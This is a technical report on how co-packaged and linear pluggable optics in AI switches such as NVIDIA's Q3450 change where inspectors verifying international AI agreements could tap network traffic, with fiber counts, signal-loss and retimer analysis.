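# Co-packaged and linear-drive optics in AI switches and the loss of places to tap the network

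## How AI switches send data and where an inspector could copy it

AI data centers run large models on thousands of specialized processors, or AI chips, at once. Each chip does part of the work and exchanges intermediate results with the others through a network of cables and switches. A switch receives data on one cable and sends it out on the cable that leads toward its destination. This traffic is a fairly direct record of what the chips are computing. States that agreed to limit AI development would need a way to check on each other, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists network taps among six largely independent ways to do so. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and an inspector then checks the copy against what the operator declared.

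A capture point is any place on the path between two chips where someone could copy the traffic for an inspector. Its usefulness depends on the form the data takes there and on who controls the equipment.

### The networks inside an AI data center

*400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics* (Nowell and Roberts, 2026), a talk by two Cisco engineers, divides the network into parts with different cabling. The scale-up network connects a group of AI chips so closely that they behave like one machine. Its links are short and very dense, and copper is still preferred for them, though optics are coming. The scale-out network connects those groups across the building, over distances that require optical fiber. A separate front-end network connects the servers to the outside world.

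For an inspector, it is just as important to distinguish boundary traffic, which enters or leaves the data center (north-south), from internal traffic, which stays inside it (east-west). Internal traffic is far larger. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, gives the example of a unit of 256 NVIDIA chips that serves a chatbot. The unit produces about 385,000 output tokens a second, at 250 bytes each including their packaging, so it sends roughly 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s) across the boundary. The same unit could have 204.8 terabits per second of scale-out capacity, more than 250,000 times as much. The ratio is loose because the first figure counts only chatbot answers and the second is installed capacity, not measured traffic, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The new optics mostly affect the internal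 links.

### The path of one message

AI chips training a model together need each other's gradients, which are lists of adjustments to the model that each chip computes from its share of the training data. A gradient starts as digital bits in the chip that computed it. Short electrical links inside the server carry it to the network card, which splits it into packets, adds an address to each and includes redundant bits so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. Inside the card the data is still digital, so any circuit with access to it could copy it exactly.

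Once the bits leave the card's chip, the signal is analog. The card spreads the bits over several lanes. A lane is one stream of symbols on one pair of wires or, later on the path, on one fiber or one wavelength of light. Lanes in current AI networks run at about 100 or 200 Gb/s, and an 800 Gb/s port commonly uses eight lanes of 100. Each symbol is one of four voltage levels, a scheme called PAM4 (four-level pulse amplitude modulation). Four levels encode two bits, so a 100 Gb/s lane needs only a little over 50 billion symbols a second. But the levels are closer together than they would be with only two, so less noise is enough to make a receiver read the wrong level.

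Such signals lose power quickly on a circuit board. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power that went in divided by the power that came out. A loss of 3 dB leaves half the power, 10 dB leaves a tenth and 20 dB a hundredth. Successive losses add, so 1.5 dB in a fiber and 0.7 dB in a connector make 2.2 dB. The worst stretch of board is in the switch, where, according to *Volumetric Evanescent Edge Coupling for Fiber-to-Chip Optical I/O* (2026), the signal has to travel several centimeters between the switch chip (the processor that routes packets) and the front panel. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the electrical loss at 22 dB, which means that less than one percent of the power arrives. NVIDIA sells the alternative, so its figure may make the old design look worse than it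 is, but the loss is large enough that the industry has long put a chip at the far end to deal with it.

That chip sits in the pluggable module, a replaceable transceiver about as long as a finger that slides into a cage on the front panel. Engineers usually call the chip a DSP (digital signal processor), but "retimer" is more descriptive because the chip recovers the bits from a degraded signal and sends them on clean. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) attributes the need for retimers to signal loss between the switch chip and the module, and gives 21 picojoules per bit as the typical energy use of a module with one. At 800 Gb/s that is about 17 watts per module, and a large switch has dozens of modules. Most of the pressure to change the optics comes from this power use.

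After the retimer, an electronic chip and a photonic chip encode the symbols in laser light. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025), an explainer from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, calls this pair the optical engine. Shainer (2025), presenting NVIDIA's switches at the Hot Chips conference, diagrams the full conventional chain for a switch port: the switch chip on its substrate, the circuit board, the cage, and a transceiver with its own retimer and laser.

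The fiber carries the four voltages as four levels of brightness, and nothing processes the signal along the way. At the switch, a second module turns the light back into an electrical signal and cleans it, and the board carries it to the switch chip. The chip recovers the bits, corrects errors, reads the address and picks an output port. The data then leaves through the board, a module and fiber. A gradient sent to a distant chip may cross several switches, and at each one it goes from light to an analog electrical signal to digital bits and back again.

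Fiber comes in two kinds. Multimode fiber has a core about 50 micrometers wide, in which light takes many paths at once. The paths differ in length, so the symbols smear into each other, which limits the reach to about 100 meters for a common type of 400 Gb/s link. But multimode fiber works with cheap 850-nanometer lasers. Single-mode fiber has a core about 9 micrometers wide, in which light can take only one path. It needs more expensive lasers, usually at 1310 nanometers inside data centers, but even short-reach single-mode links cover 500 meters.

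In AI clusters, multimode fiber is harder to tap than single-mode fiber. Cankaya finds passive taps mostly impractical on the clusters' multimode links, which run at 400 Gb/s and above. These links have little light to spare, and no suitable amplifier exists at 850 nanometers to strengthen a weak copy. Siemon's *Optical Network Tapping*, a cabling vendor's guide, states that passive taps work with both kinds of fiber, but it covers data networks in general, including ones at 1 to 10 Gb/s, so Cankaya's finding is the relevant one for AI clusters. The difficulty of tapping multimode fiber may matter less with time, because the coming Ethernet standard for 200 Gb/s lanes that Nowell and Roberts describe specifies only single-mode fiber, and work on a multimode version for 30 to 50 meters has just started.

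### Splitting the light

A passive tap is an unpowered optical splitter. Gigamon's *Understanding Network TAPs*, a 2019 paper from a maker of such equipment, describes two constructions. In the older one, the manufacturer melts two fibers together so that part of the light crosses between them. In the newer one, an angled, partly reflective film diverts part of the beam. Both have one fiber going in and two coming out. The live leg continues to the intended receiver, and the monitor leg goes to the inspector's receiver. The construction fixes the share of light each leg gets, for example 90 percent and 10 percent. Each fiber in a link needs its own splitter, so a link needs two if its two directions travel in separate fibers, as they usually do, and more if it runs its lanes over parallel fibers.

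The splitter is unusually well suited to two parties who distrust each other because it needs nothing from the switch. It acts on the light between two machines, whoever built them and whatever software they run, so no vendor has to open an interface. The operator does have to let someone into the cabling, and the link goes down while that person works. The splitter also adds negligible delay, since light crosses ten extra centimeters of glass in about half a nanosecond.

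A splitter dims the light on the live leg but cannot change the data it carries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) relies on this in its design for a device that records boundary traffic. The design adds optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, so that nobody can send anything back up the monitor leg. The paper describes the result as placing "the root of trust in physics". The design also puts a splitter on the inspector's own outgoing line, so that the inspected party can see every bit that leaves the building and neither side has to rely on the other's processors.

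The remaining advantage is that people can check a splitter by eye. These authors do not say so, but it follows from the construction. A splitter has three fiber ends and no firmware or memory, and a light meter confirms the splitting ratio. No comparably simple check exists for chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary who tampers with a chip in design or manufacture. Visual inspection can show that a particular fiber has a splitter on it, but not whether the operator has laid another fiber elsewhere.

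A splitter also delivers only light, so the inspector needs a photodetector, signal processing and digital logic to read the copy. The splitter takes that light from the link itself. Every link has a link budget, which is the optical loss, in decibels, that it can have between transmitter and receiver and still work. At AI speeds, a splitter uses up a good part of that budget.

### Active taps, and the trouble with copper

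An active tap receives the signal, recovers the data and retransmits it to both the destination and the monitor. It needs power, and if the power fails, so does the link unless the tap has a bypass. It also adds a processor to the live path that both sides have to trust or watch. Unlike a splitter, it can change the timing of packets and overwrite unused header fields, which removes places where an operator could hide messages. Cankaya therefore prefers active taps at the boundary, where volumes are small and chatbot users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds per token, and passive taps on the internal links, where speed matters most.

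Nobody can split a copper link passively at these speeds, because any tap has to digitize the signal first. Cankaya writes that on the newest lanes this means compensating for up to 45 dB of loss. At that loss, about one part in 30,000 of the original power is left, which is too little for the receiver to share with a tap. Recovering bits from such a signal is what a retimer does, so a tap on copper amounts to an extra chip in the live path.

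Copper is common for short links between AI chips, up to about 3 to 5 meters and mostly within a rack. NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack-sized machine of 72 AI chips, uses copper for its scale-up network. Passive taps could not copy traffic that stayed inside such a rack even before the move to co-packaged and linear-drive optics.

### Five places to copy, and who controls them

Starting at the switch and moving toward the AI chip, an inspector has five candidates.

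1. Inside the switch chip the data is already digital. Many switches offer port mirroring, a software function that duplicates packets to a spare port, but Gigamon warns that mirrored packets have the lowest priority, so a busy switch drops them, and that operators can easily reconfigure the function. Cankaya considers a modified switch chip with copying built in, which would take little silicon area and add no delay to live traffic. Only the chip's vendor could make one. The vendor determines what copying is possible, and the operator's settings determine whether it happens.

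2. On the circuit board the signal is electrical and analog, and a tap would be a retimer with an extra output. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds per hop by Cankaya's estimate, probably more at the newest speeds, and standard ones have no external connection for the bits they recover. The switch manufacturer controls the board, and the retimer's vendor would have to add the connection.

3. In the pluggable module a conventional retimer already holds clean bits for a moment. Modules are replaceable and come from several suppliers, so an inspector could at least ask for a particular make. But Nowell and Roberts present on-site firmware updates as a selling point, and an operator who can update a module can also change what it does. Control lies with the module's maker and, after delivery, with the operator.

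4. On the fiber the data is light. The operator owns the cable and can refuse access to it. Once a splitter is in place, though, the operator cannot change what goes down the monitor leg without either touching the glass or changing the live signal as well.

5. In the network card the data is digital again. Cankaya lists commercial cards that capture and timestamp traffic at up to two times 200 Gb/s, which financial firms use for trading surveillance. In an AI data center the card sits in the inspected party's server, under that party's software, and its vendor decides which functions it has.

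Fiber is the only one of these places where an inspector can get a copy that has not passed through a chip provided by the inspected party or its supplier. Anywhere else, the inspector has to trust that chip in order to trust the copy.

The word "host" has two meanings here. To an optics engineer, the host is the switch or router that a module plugs into, and the "host ASIC" is the chip inside it that drives the optics. In arms control, the host is the state that receives the inspectors. When an engineer writes that a function moves to the host, it moves from the module into the switch chip, but a diplomat could reasonably think it comes under the inspected state's control. From here on, "switch chip" means the host ASIC, and "inspected party" means the operator or state whose data center the inspector checks. Cankaya and colleagues call the inspected party the Prover and the inspector the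 Verifier.

Two newer switch designs do without the conventional optical module. Linear pluggable optics keep a module in the front panel but remove its retimer, so the switch chip drives the light directly. Co-packaged optics drop the module and put the optical engine in the same package as the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path from centimeters to millimeters, and in NVIDIA's description the fiber connects directly to the engine beside the chip. Both designs remove some of the points in the module or on the board where an inspector could copy data. A stronger claim, which should be tested, is that they also remove the fiber an inspector could tap, so copying has to move into silicon that the inspected party controls.

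## What co-packaged optics moves into the switch and what fiber remains outside

Co-packaged optics leaves the fiber between machines in place. NVIDIA sells much the same switch in two versions, the Quantum-X800 Q3400, which takes pluggable modules, and the Q3450, which has co-packaged optics. Both have 144 ports of 800 Gb/s and 1,152 fibers at the front panel. The parts that co-packaging removes sit between the front panel and the switch chip.

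### Inside the Q3450

The Q3450 is a liquid-cooled box about 18 centimeters high that uses InfiniBand, a network technology that competes with Ethernet in AI clusters. It contains four switch chips that each handle 28.8 terabits per second (Tb/s). Six small assemblies surround each chip, and each holds three optical engines, for a total of 18 engines per chip and 72 in the box.

In each optical engine, the photonic chip receives steady laser light, and tiny ring-shaped modulators vary the light's brightness to encode data at 200 Gb/s per lane. NVIDIA gives each engine 18 fibers: eight for sending, eight for receiving and two that bring in laser light. Each data fiber carries one lane, so an engine can carry 1.6 Tb/s in each direction.

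The lasers are outside the package. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in their industry analysis *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, describe the laser as often the most common point of failure, which is why most co-packaged designs put it in a module that a technician can remove. The Q3450 has 18 of these modules with eight lasers in each. Each laser supplies the four sending lanes of one port. Its light carries no data when it enters the engine, so a splitter on a laser fiber would not capture any traffic. Of the 1,296 fibers that leave the four chip packages, 144 bring in laser light and 1,152 carry data.

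The data fibers then have to run from the engines to the front panel. According to APNIC, the short fibers that come out of an engine are too fragile to go that far, so they usually meet longer, sturdier ones at a connector inside the box. Routing them is awkward because every fiber needs its own length, and a tight bend weakens the light or breaks the glass. In the Q3450, cassettes hold the fiber ribbons in place. Patel and colleagues write that to replace a broken fiber, an engineer has to open the chassis, detach the fiber unit and thread in a new one without disturbing the others.

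The fibers end at the front panel in MPO (multi-fiber push-on) connectors, which join many fibers at once. Each port uses eight fibers, four in each direction. NVIDIA instructs users to plug single-mode fiber directly into these connectors. Beyond the connectors, the cabling looks like that of any other optical switch.

NVIDIA's Ethernet line, Spectrum-X Photonics, has the same general layout with denser parts. Its smaller model, the SN6810, has one 102.4 Tb/s chip package with 32 working engines, each with 16 lanes in each direction. NVIDIA solders these engines to the package and makes the fiber connector detachable instead, so that a machine can attach the fibers in the last step of assembly. Patel and colleagues count 36 engines per package, including four spares, because a soldered engine is hard to replace if it fails. An inspector relying on fiber counts would want to know whether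 the spare engines have fibers and where those fibers end.

Co-packaging shortens the electrical path, which NVIDIA claims cuts the electrical loss from as much as 22 dB to about 4 dB. At 4 dB of loss, about 40 percent of the power arrives, and a signal that strong does not need a retimer. NVIDIA also advertises "63x better signal integrity", but this is the same claim in other units, since the 18 dB difference is a power ratio of 63. The energy saving, at least, has outside support. Patel and colleagues cite Meta's tests of a Broadcom co-packaged switch, whose optics used about 5.4 watts per 800 Gb/s, compared with about 15 watts for a comparable pluggable module.

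### Near-packaged optics and Broadcom's switches

Engineers disagree about how close the optics must be to count as co-packaged. Patel and colleagues define near-packaged optics as having the optical engine on its own substrate next to the switch chip's package, usually in a socket, with a short copper path between the two. On-board optics put the engine farther away, on the main circuit board inside the box. Patel and colleagues concede that a purist might call the Q3450 near-packaged because its assemblies plug into sockets.

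The label makes no difference to tapping the fiber, because all of these designs turn the signal into light inside the box and send it out through the front panel on fiber. A socket could still matter to an inspector, because someone could in principle replace a socketed engine with one from a supplier that both sides trust. Replacing a soldered engine would mean replacing the whole package.

Broadcom, the other large maker of switch chips, sells co-packaged chips that other companies build into switches. Its first, Humboldt, was largely a proof of concept. It handled 25.6 Tb/s, half through optical engines and half through ordinary electrical connections. One intended use was a top-of-rack switch, with copper to the nearby servers and fiber to the rest of the network. Passive taps could copy only the optical half of such a switch's traffic.

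Bailly, the second generation, is fully optical. It has eight engines of 6.4 Tb/s, each with 64 lanes of 100 Gb/s. APNIC reports that Broadcom glues the fibers permanently to the engines, and infers that each fiber carries four lanes, each at a different wavelength. If so, each engine needs 16 pairs of fibers and the whole switch needs 256 data fibers, compared with 1,024 if each fiber carried one lane.

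One co-packaged switch has far fewer external fibers than its bandwidth suggests because each fiber carries four wavelengths. This reduction doesn't come from co-packaging, since the pluggable module in Meta's comparison also combined four wavelengths in a fiber. The traffic can still be tapped. One splitter on such a fiber copies all four lanes at once, so an inspector needs fewer splitters for the same traffic, but the inspector's receiver then has to separate the wavelengths.

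Patel and colleagues expect the next generation of co-packaged switches to go back to one lane per fiber. Broadcom's newest design, Davisson, has 16 optical engines and a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s. Patel and colleagues also cite a report that the Japanese company NTT is buying Broadcom's bare switch chips and adding its own optical engines. If that is right, the switch chip and the optics can come from different companies, even in a co-packaged design.

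### Counting the fibers of the Q3400 and the Q3450

| | Q3400 (pluggable) | Q3450 (co-packaged) |
|---|---|---|
| Ports of 800 Gb/s | 144 | 144 |
| Total bandwidth | 115.2 Tb/s | 115.2 Tb/s |
| Data connections on the front panel | 72 cages for modules | 144 MPO connectors |
| Optical modules in a full switch | 72 | none |
| Lasers | 576, inside the optical modules | 144, in 18 laser modules |
| Fibers that carry data | 1,152 | 1,152 |

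The count for the Q3400 assumes that every port has an optical module. The module that NVIDIA lists for linking a pluggable switch to the Q3450 serves two ports and uses the DR4 format, which gives each of a port's four lanes its own fiber in each direction. The total is therefore 144 ports × 4 lanes × 2 directions, or 1,152 fibers. The laser figure comes from Shainer's slides, which show eight lasers in a 1.6 Tb/s module and two for the same bandwidth in a co-packaged switch.

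The same multiplication gives the Q3450's fiber count from its external ports. One passage in NVIDIA's manual describes 72 connectors with two ports each, but the manual's specifications list 144 connectors, as does NVIDIA's datasheet of September 2026. Both descriptions give 144 ports, each with four lanes in each direction, so the number of fibers is the same.

The count can also be made from inside the switch. Optics & Photonics News' *NVIDIA Looks to Co-Packaged Optics for AI Factories* gives 288 data links for each chip package, or 1,152 for all four, which matches the front-panel count. This match is useful to an inspector because if 1,152 data fibers leave the engines and 1,152 reach the front panel, none are left to connect the four chips to each other inside the box. If the operator installed the published design, all data that leaves a chip as light also passes through the front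 panel.

According to its datasheet, the Q3450 also keeps a separate cage for a pluggable module, which connects the switch to NVIDIA's network management software at 400 Gb/s. This link is half the speed of a normal port but can still carry substantial traffic, so an inspector would have to cover it too.

A server connected to the Q3450 has an ordinary pluggable module at its end of the fiber. NVIDIA's parts list for the switch includes an 800 Gb/s module for the network card on the "compute side", and a video on NVIDIA's photonics page shows the switch connected to racks of AI chips through pluggable modules. Patel and colleagues model a "full transition" in which only the front-end network still has modules, but the system on sale today still uses modules at the servers. A link from the Q3450 to a pluggable switch also needs a module at the far end. Only a link between two Q3450s uses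 a fiber cable with no modules.

NVIDIA labels the server and pluggable-switch modules in these mixed links "CPO interoperable", and both work at 1310 nanometers over single-mode fiber. A conventional module can therefore receive the Q3450's signal. An inspector could start with the same kind of receiver, although a weakened copy of the signal is harder to read than the original.

NVIDIA supports only cables and modules that it has qualified or approved. A splitter adds a component and extra connectors to the link, so an operator who inserts one without NVIDIA's approval could lose support for the network. The manual also applies this rule to pluggable switches, so co-packaging did not create the problem.

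Co-packaging can increase the amount of tappable fiber. The cages of a pluggable switch can hold copper cables, and NVIDIA recommends the Q3300, a liquid-cooled relative of the Q3400, for data centers that want either optics or copper. The datasheet describes the Q3450 as "optics-only". An operator who replaces a switch that had copper on some ports with a Q3450 has to run fiber to those ports, and a passive tap can then copy traffic it couldn't reach before.

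Photographs in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* are consistent with the count. They show two of the Ethernet switches in a rack, with dense bundles of yellow fiber fanning out from both sides of each one.

### What disappears at the switch

Patel and colleagues put the electrical path in a conventional switch at 15 to 30 centimeters. In the Q3450, that path stays inside the chip package, which removes two of the places where an inspector could have copied data. The fast signals do not cross the circuit board, so they cannot be tapped there, and the data ports use no modules, so there is no module retimer to tap.

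Common standards generally let customers buy the pluggable module from a different company than the switch. Although the module was not an independent capture point, an inspector could therefore have asked for one from a neutral supplier, or for a modified one with an extra output. The vendor of a co-packaged switch chooses the optics and supplies them with the switch. Patel and colleagues mention this as a commercial worry because customers lose bargaining power, but it would limit an inspector in the same way.

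How much this matters depends on the link. A link between a server and a Q3450 still has a module at the server, and both directions of traffic pass through it. An inspector could therefore still copy everything the servers send to the switches or receive from them, but only with equipment plugged into the inspected party's own servers. Between two Q3450s, the data travels by cable from one NVIDIA package to another. The external fiber becomes more important to an inspector because it is the only place on such a link where anyone could attach something without opening a switch.

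Co-packaged optics also adds fiber inside the switch. *Propelling AI Connectivity with Co-Packaged Optics Collaboration*, from Corning, which supplies fiber for these switches, describes the technology as extending the fiber connection up to the photonic chips. The Q3450 therefore has more fiber than the Q3400, but an inspector gains little from it because the internal fibers are hard to reach and carry the same light that comes out at the front panel.

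### Cross-connections that move into the box

The Q3450 also changes how the cables between servers and switches fan out. It has four 28.8 Tb/s chips, but APNIC suspected in 2025 that it was not a true 115.2 Tb/s switch. Servers on different chips can reach each other only if the chips are linked, and the usual way of linking them requires several more chips.

In the wiring that Patel and colleagues describe, each port has four lanes, and each lane goes to a different chip. Each chip therefore has one lane from every port, 144 in all, and can pass data from any port to any other. A server with a lot of data to send spreads it over all four lanes, and the four chips work in parallel without needing to exchange data with each other. Engineers call this a multi-plane network. A fiber shuffle crosses the fibers so that bundles grouped by port become bundles grouped by chip.

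NVIDIA's larger Ethernet switch, the SN6800, has four of the same chip package instead of the SN6810's one, for a total of 409.6 Tb/s. NVIDIA lists it with 512 ports of 800 Gb/s or 2,048 ports of 200 Gb/s, and credits the integrated fiber shuffle for these port counts. At one lane per fiber, the SN6800 would have 4,096 data fibers at its front panel. The four packages have 2,048 lanes in each direction, which also makes 4,096 fibers, so the shuffle again only rearranges them.

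An operator could build the same network from four SN6810s, each set up as 512 ports of 200 Gb/s. Every server connection would then split into four, with one lane going to each switch. Operators do this today with patch panels, boxes containing only crossed fibers, or octopus cables, which have one plug at one end and several at the other. The SN6800 makes these unnecessary.

Some fiber that used to run in the open, where people could easily plug and unplug cables, is now inside a closed chassis. This is the closest the claim about lost fiber comes to being true. A patch panel would have been a convenient place for splitters because it gathers the fibers from many machines and gives a technician room to work. An inspector could also have traced by hand which lane leads to which switch. With the shuffle inside the chassis, the inspector would need to open it or rely on the vendor's drawings.

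The traffic is still available, however, because all eight fibers of each port come out of the front panel before any crossing takes place. The inspector can put the splitters there or install a new panel for them, but would need to tap all eight fibers to see all the traffic. Each lane carries only the part of the port's traffic that goes through one chip, so tapping a single pair of fibers would show roughly a quarter of what the server sent and received, and the inspector could not choose which quarter.

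### Fewer layers of switches

Switches with more ports also change the network's layout. A large cluster has too many servers for one switch, so operators arrange switches in layers. The bottom layer connects to the endpoints, which are the AI servers' network cards, and the layers above connect the lower switches to each other.

Suppose that every switch has k ports and that all endpoints must be able to send at full speed at the same time. A switch in the bottom layer then uses half of its ports for endpoints and half for links upward. A switch in the top layer has nothing above it, so all k of its ports lead down, each to a different switch. In a network of two layers there can be at most k bottom switches with k/2 endpoints each, or k²/2 endpoints. Every further layer multiplies this by k/2. With L layers, the largest possible number of endpoints is

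2 × (k/2)^L

For two layers of 144-port switches, the formula gives 10,368 endpoints, the number NVIDIA quotes for the Q3400. For the 128-port SN6810, it gives 8,192. The 512-port SN6800 has four times as many ports as the SN6810 and allows sixteen times as many endpoints, 131,072.

The number of links follows from the same assumption. If N endpoints can all send at full speed, there must be N links from the endpoints to the bottom layer, another N from the bottom layer to the one above, and so on, which makes N × L in total. Patel and colleagues' parts count for a cluster of 18,432 GPUs with two layers confirms this. They list 18,432 single modules for the servers and 27,648 double modules for the switches, which makes 73,728 link ends, or 36,864 links. That is exactly two per GPU. (The cluster is too large for a single two-layer network of 144-port switches, so it presumably uses finer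 ports or several networks side by side, but this does not change the count.)

A cluster with 100,000 endpoints needs three layers and 300,000 links with SN6810s at 800 Gb/s per port, but only two layers and 200,000 links with SN6800s. The endpoints still need their 100,000 links, so the whole reduction is in the links between switches, which drop from 200,000 to 100,000. At eight fibers per link, this removes 800,000 fibers that someone could have tapped. The reduction is smaller if the operator installs fewer links in the upper layers, as many do.

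Co-packaging is only partly responsible for flatter networks. The pluggable Q3400 has the same 144 ports as the co-packaged Q3450, so replacing one with the other doesn't remove a network layer. Operators can also flatten a network with smaller switches and many octopus cables, though the SN6800 makes this much easier. Patel and colleagues write that customers could use it to flatten their networks and consider this a possible selling point, but they don't predict that customers will do so.

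Removing a switch layer reduces the number of fibers more than it reduces the traffic an inspector can see. A packet between two servers crosses up to six links in a three-layer network and up to four in a two-layer network. The first and last links always connect to the servers, and removing a layer leaves them in place. Taps on all these server links would therefore catch every packet between servers at least once, regardless of the number of layers. The removed links mostly carried the same packets again.

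Those further copies still let an inspector check that a switch passes traffic on unchanged, by comparing what enters it with what leaves it. A network with fewer layers has fewer places to make this comparison. Some data also appears only between switches. For example, NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches can add up the gradients from many AI chips and send only the sum to the next layer. An inspector with copies from all the endpoints could calculate the expected sum, but would need a tap between the switches to see the one actually sent.

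## How linear pluggable optics changes the signal on the fiber

Linear pluggable optics (LPO) leaves all the external fiber in place, so the claim that the new optics remove tappable fiber is literally false for LPO. A linear module uses the same front-panel cage and the same kind of cable as an ordinary one. In *800G Linear Direct Drive Network System Design & Implementation*, Luo, Fang and colleagues tested such modules over standard fiber cables of up to 500 meters. The light in the fiber is different with LPO, however, and an inspector may find it harder to read.

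### What the retimer does

As a signal crosses the switch's circuit board, its symbols spread out, and each one leaves a tail that overlaps the symbols after it. At 100 Gb/s per lane, a symbol lasts about 19 picoseconds. The retimer first equalizes the signal by boosting the high frequencies, which the board weakens most, and subtracting the tails. It then recovers the clock by working out from the signal when each symbol starts and ends. Finally, it decides which of the four levels each symbol was meant to have and transmits a new symbol with clean levels and regular timing. It does the same for signals arriving from the fiber.

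This divides the path between two switch chips into three stretches: the first board, the fiber and the second board. Distortion from one stretch doesn't carry over into the next. Calvin and Louchet (2025) explain in *OIF-CEI 112G Linear Pluggable Optics Validation*, a presentation from the test equipment maker Keysight, that this lets one module work with many switches and many kinds of laser and modulator.

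A linear module has only analog amplifiers. On the way out, a driver strengthens the electrical signal so that it can control the laser or modulator. On the way in, a second amplifier turns the weak current from the photodetector into a usable voltage. The rest of the work falls to the switch chips. Luo and colleagues describe the whole link as a chain of filters. If X is the signal the sending chip wants to transmit, the signal Y that the far chip finally reads is, at each frequency,

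Y = H₁ × H₂ × H₃ × H₄ × X

H₁ is the correction the sending chip applies in advance, H₂ the effect of the sending path, H₃ the effect of the receiving path and H₄ the correction in the receiving chip. Engineers adjust H₁ and H₄ to bring the product H₁H₂H₃H₄ as close to 1 as possible. This only works if everything in between is linear, so that doubling the input doubles the output. Lasers and modulators are only approximately linear, and linear filters cannot undo the remaining error.

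The switch chips can do this because their makers had already built them to drive copper cables. Nowell and Roberts give this as the reason linear optics works at 100 Gb/s per lane. *Linear Drive Pluggable Optics* (2023), an explainer from the industry standards group OIF, similarly credits much of the innovation to the switch chip's transmit and receive circuits and calls it a myth that the modules do something new. The chip in Luo and colleagues' prototype could tolerate 40 dB of chip-to-chip loss.

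### Half-retimed modules and co-packaged optics

Some modules have a retimer only on the transmit side. Vendors call these linear receive optics (LRO), transmit-retimed optics (TRO) or half-retimed modules. The table's energy figures for pluggable modules come from Calvin and Louchet, and its figure for co-packaged optics is derived from Meta's measurement of 5.4 watts per 800 Gb/s.

| Design | Retimer before the fiber | Retimer after the fiber | Energy per bit |
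|---|---|---|---|
| Retimed module | yes | yes | about 17 picojoules |
| Half-retimed module | yes | no | about 12 picojoules |
| Linear module | no | no | about 7 picojoules |
| Co-packaged optics | no | no | about 7 picojoules |

The retimer before the fiber matters most to an inspector. A half-retimed module cleans the signal before turning it into light, so a splitter on its fiber gets the same kind of light as on an ordinary link. Nowell and Roberts say that half-retimed modules are intended to work with fully retimed ones, which requires the light to be the same kind. The digital copy inside the module also remains, because each direction of the link still passes through one retimer, in the sending module, instead of two.

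Neither a co-packaged switch nor a linear module has a retimer, but the light from a linear module carries much more electrical distortion. In a co-packaged switch, the electrical signal loses only about 4 dB on the way to the optics, according to NVIDIA. A linear module sits at the front panel, so its signal must first cross the full length of circuit board. The lower distortion from co-packaged optics would explain why NVIDIA can connect its co-packaged switch to conventional modules.

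### What disappears from the module

On a fully linear link, the signal exists as clean bits only in the chips at the two ends and is analog everywhere between them. An inspector can't tap the link by putting a modified retimer with an extra output into the module, because a linear module has no retimer. This loss is easier to reverse than the one in co-packaged switches, because the module is still replaceable. Ramachandra and Rezaie (2026) note in *Linear Pluggable Optics* that some Juniper switches accept linear modules without any hardware changes, so an operator could in principle put retimed modules back in the same cages.

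Ordinary modules also measure the signals they receive. Cisco's modules report the signal-to-noise ratio, the error rate before correction and the errors that remain after it. They report these separately for the light from the fiber and the electrical signal from the switch, so a technician can tell which side has the fault. A linear module cannot count errors because it never recovers the bits from the signal. Lightwave's *Overcoming Linear Pluggable Optics (LPO) deployment challenges* reports that the largest data center operators worry about losing this information.

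With linear pluggable optics (LPO), the switch chip at the far end of the link still reports error rates and signal-to-noise ratios, and the module still measures laser power and signal strength. Lightwave's *LPO MSA achieves multi-vendor interoperability* (2024) summarizes a white paper from the industry group behind LPO. According to the white paper, a technician can combine these readings to diagnose bad fiber connections, aging lasers and multipath interference, which occurs when light reflects back and forth between connectors.

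That may be enough to run a network, but it could make a splitter harder to install. A splitter adds connectors, and a dirty or badly mated connector is a common cause of multipath interference. If errors rose after the inspector's visit, it would be hard to prove whether the splitter was at fault, because the error count would come from the inspected operator's switch chip and would cover the whole path, including both circuit boards. The module's readings were never strong evidence, though, since they reached the inspector through the operator's own equipment.

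### Reading un-retimed light

An inspector's receiver has to recover the same symbols as the receiving switch chip, but from a weaker copy of the signal. On a retimed link, it only needs to correct for the optical transmitter and the fiber, while on a linear link it also has to correct for the remaining distortion from the sending switch's board and package.

For standard tests of the electrical signal from a linear receiving module, Calvin and Louchet use a reference receiver with three stages. An analog filter first boosts high frequencies. A digital filter then adds up 22 weighted samples of the signal, taken at different times, to cancel the smearing. The final stage subtracts the tail of the last symbol it decided. At 53 billion symbols a second, 22 symbols last about 0.4 nanoseconds, in which an electrical signal travels 6 or 7 centimeters along a circuit board. The digital filter can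 therefore cancel echoes between two points up to about 3 centimeters apart. Echoes between points farther apart arrive too late, so the receiver has to treat them as noise.

A receiver built for retimed links may have a shorter filter, because its designer could assume a clean transmitter. It may also be set up for similar distortion from every module. Nowell and Roberts warn that performance on linear links varies from port to port, so the inspector's receiver would have to adapt to each fiber separately.

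The usual measure of how hard a transmitter's light is to read is TDECQ (transmitter and dispersion eye closure, quaternary):

TDECQ = 10 × log₁₀ (OMA / (6 × Q × R))

OMA is the difference in optical power between the highest and lowest of the four levels. There are three gaps between the levels, so noise causes a misreading when it shifts the signal by half a gap, or OMA/6. Q is the number of standard deviations of noise that must fit into that half gap to keep errors at the target rate. A perfect signal could therefore tolerate noise with a standard deviation of OMA/(6Q). R is the noise the actual signal tolerates after a reference equalizer has cleaned it up, so a perfect transmitter has an R of OMA/(6Q) and scores 0 dB.

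For a conventional module with lanes of 100 Gb/s, NVIDIA's *Absolute Maximum Specifications* allow distortion, measured as TDECQ, of up to 3.4 dB. At that limit, the signal tolerates less than half as much noise as a perfect one would. Distortion also raises the amount of light a receiver needs. According to the data sheet, a fairly clean signal requires −3.9 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), or about 0.41 milliwatts. Above 1.4 dB of distortion, each additional decibel requires another decibel of light, so at 3.4 dB the receiver needs −1.9 dBm, or 0.65 milliwatts. A receiver that gets only a splitter's share of the light therefore has less margin for distortion.

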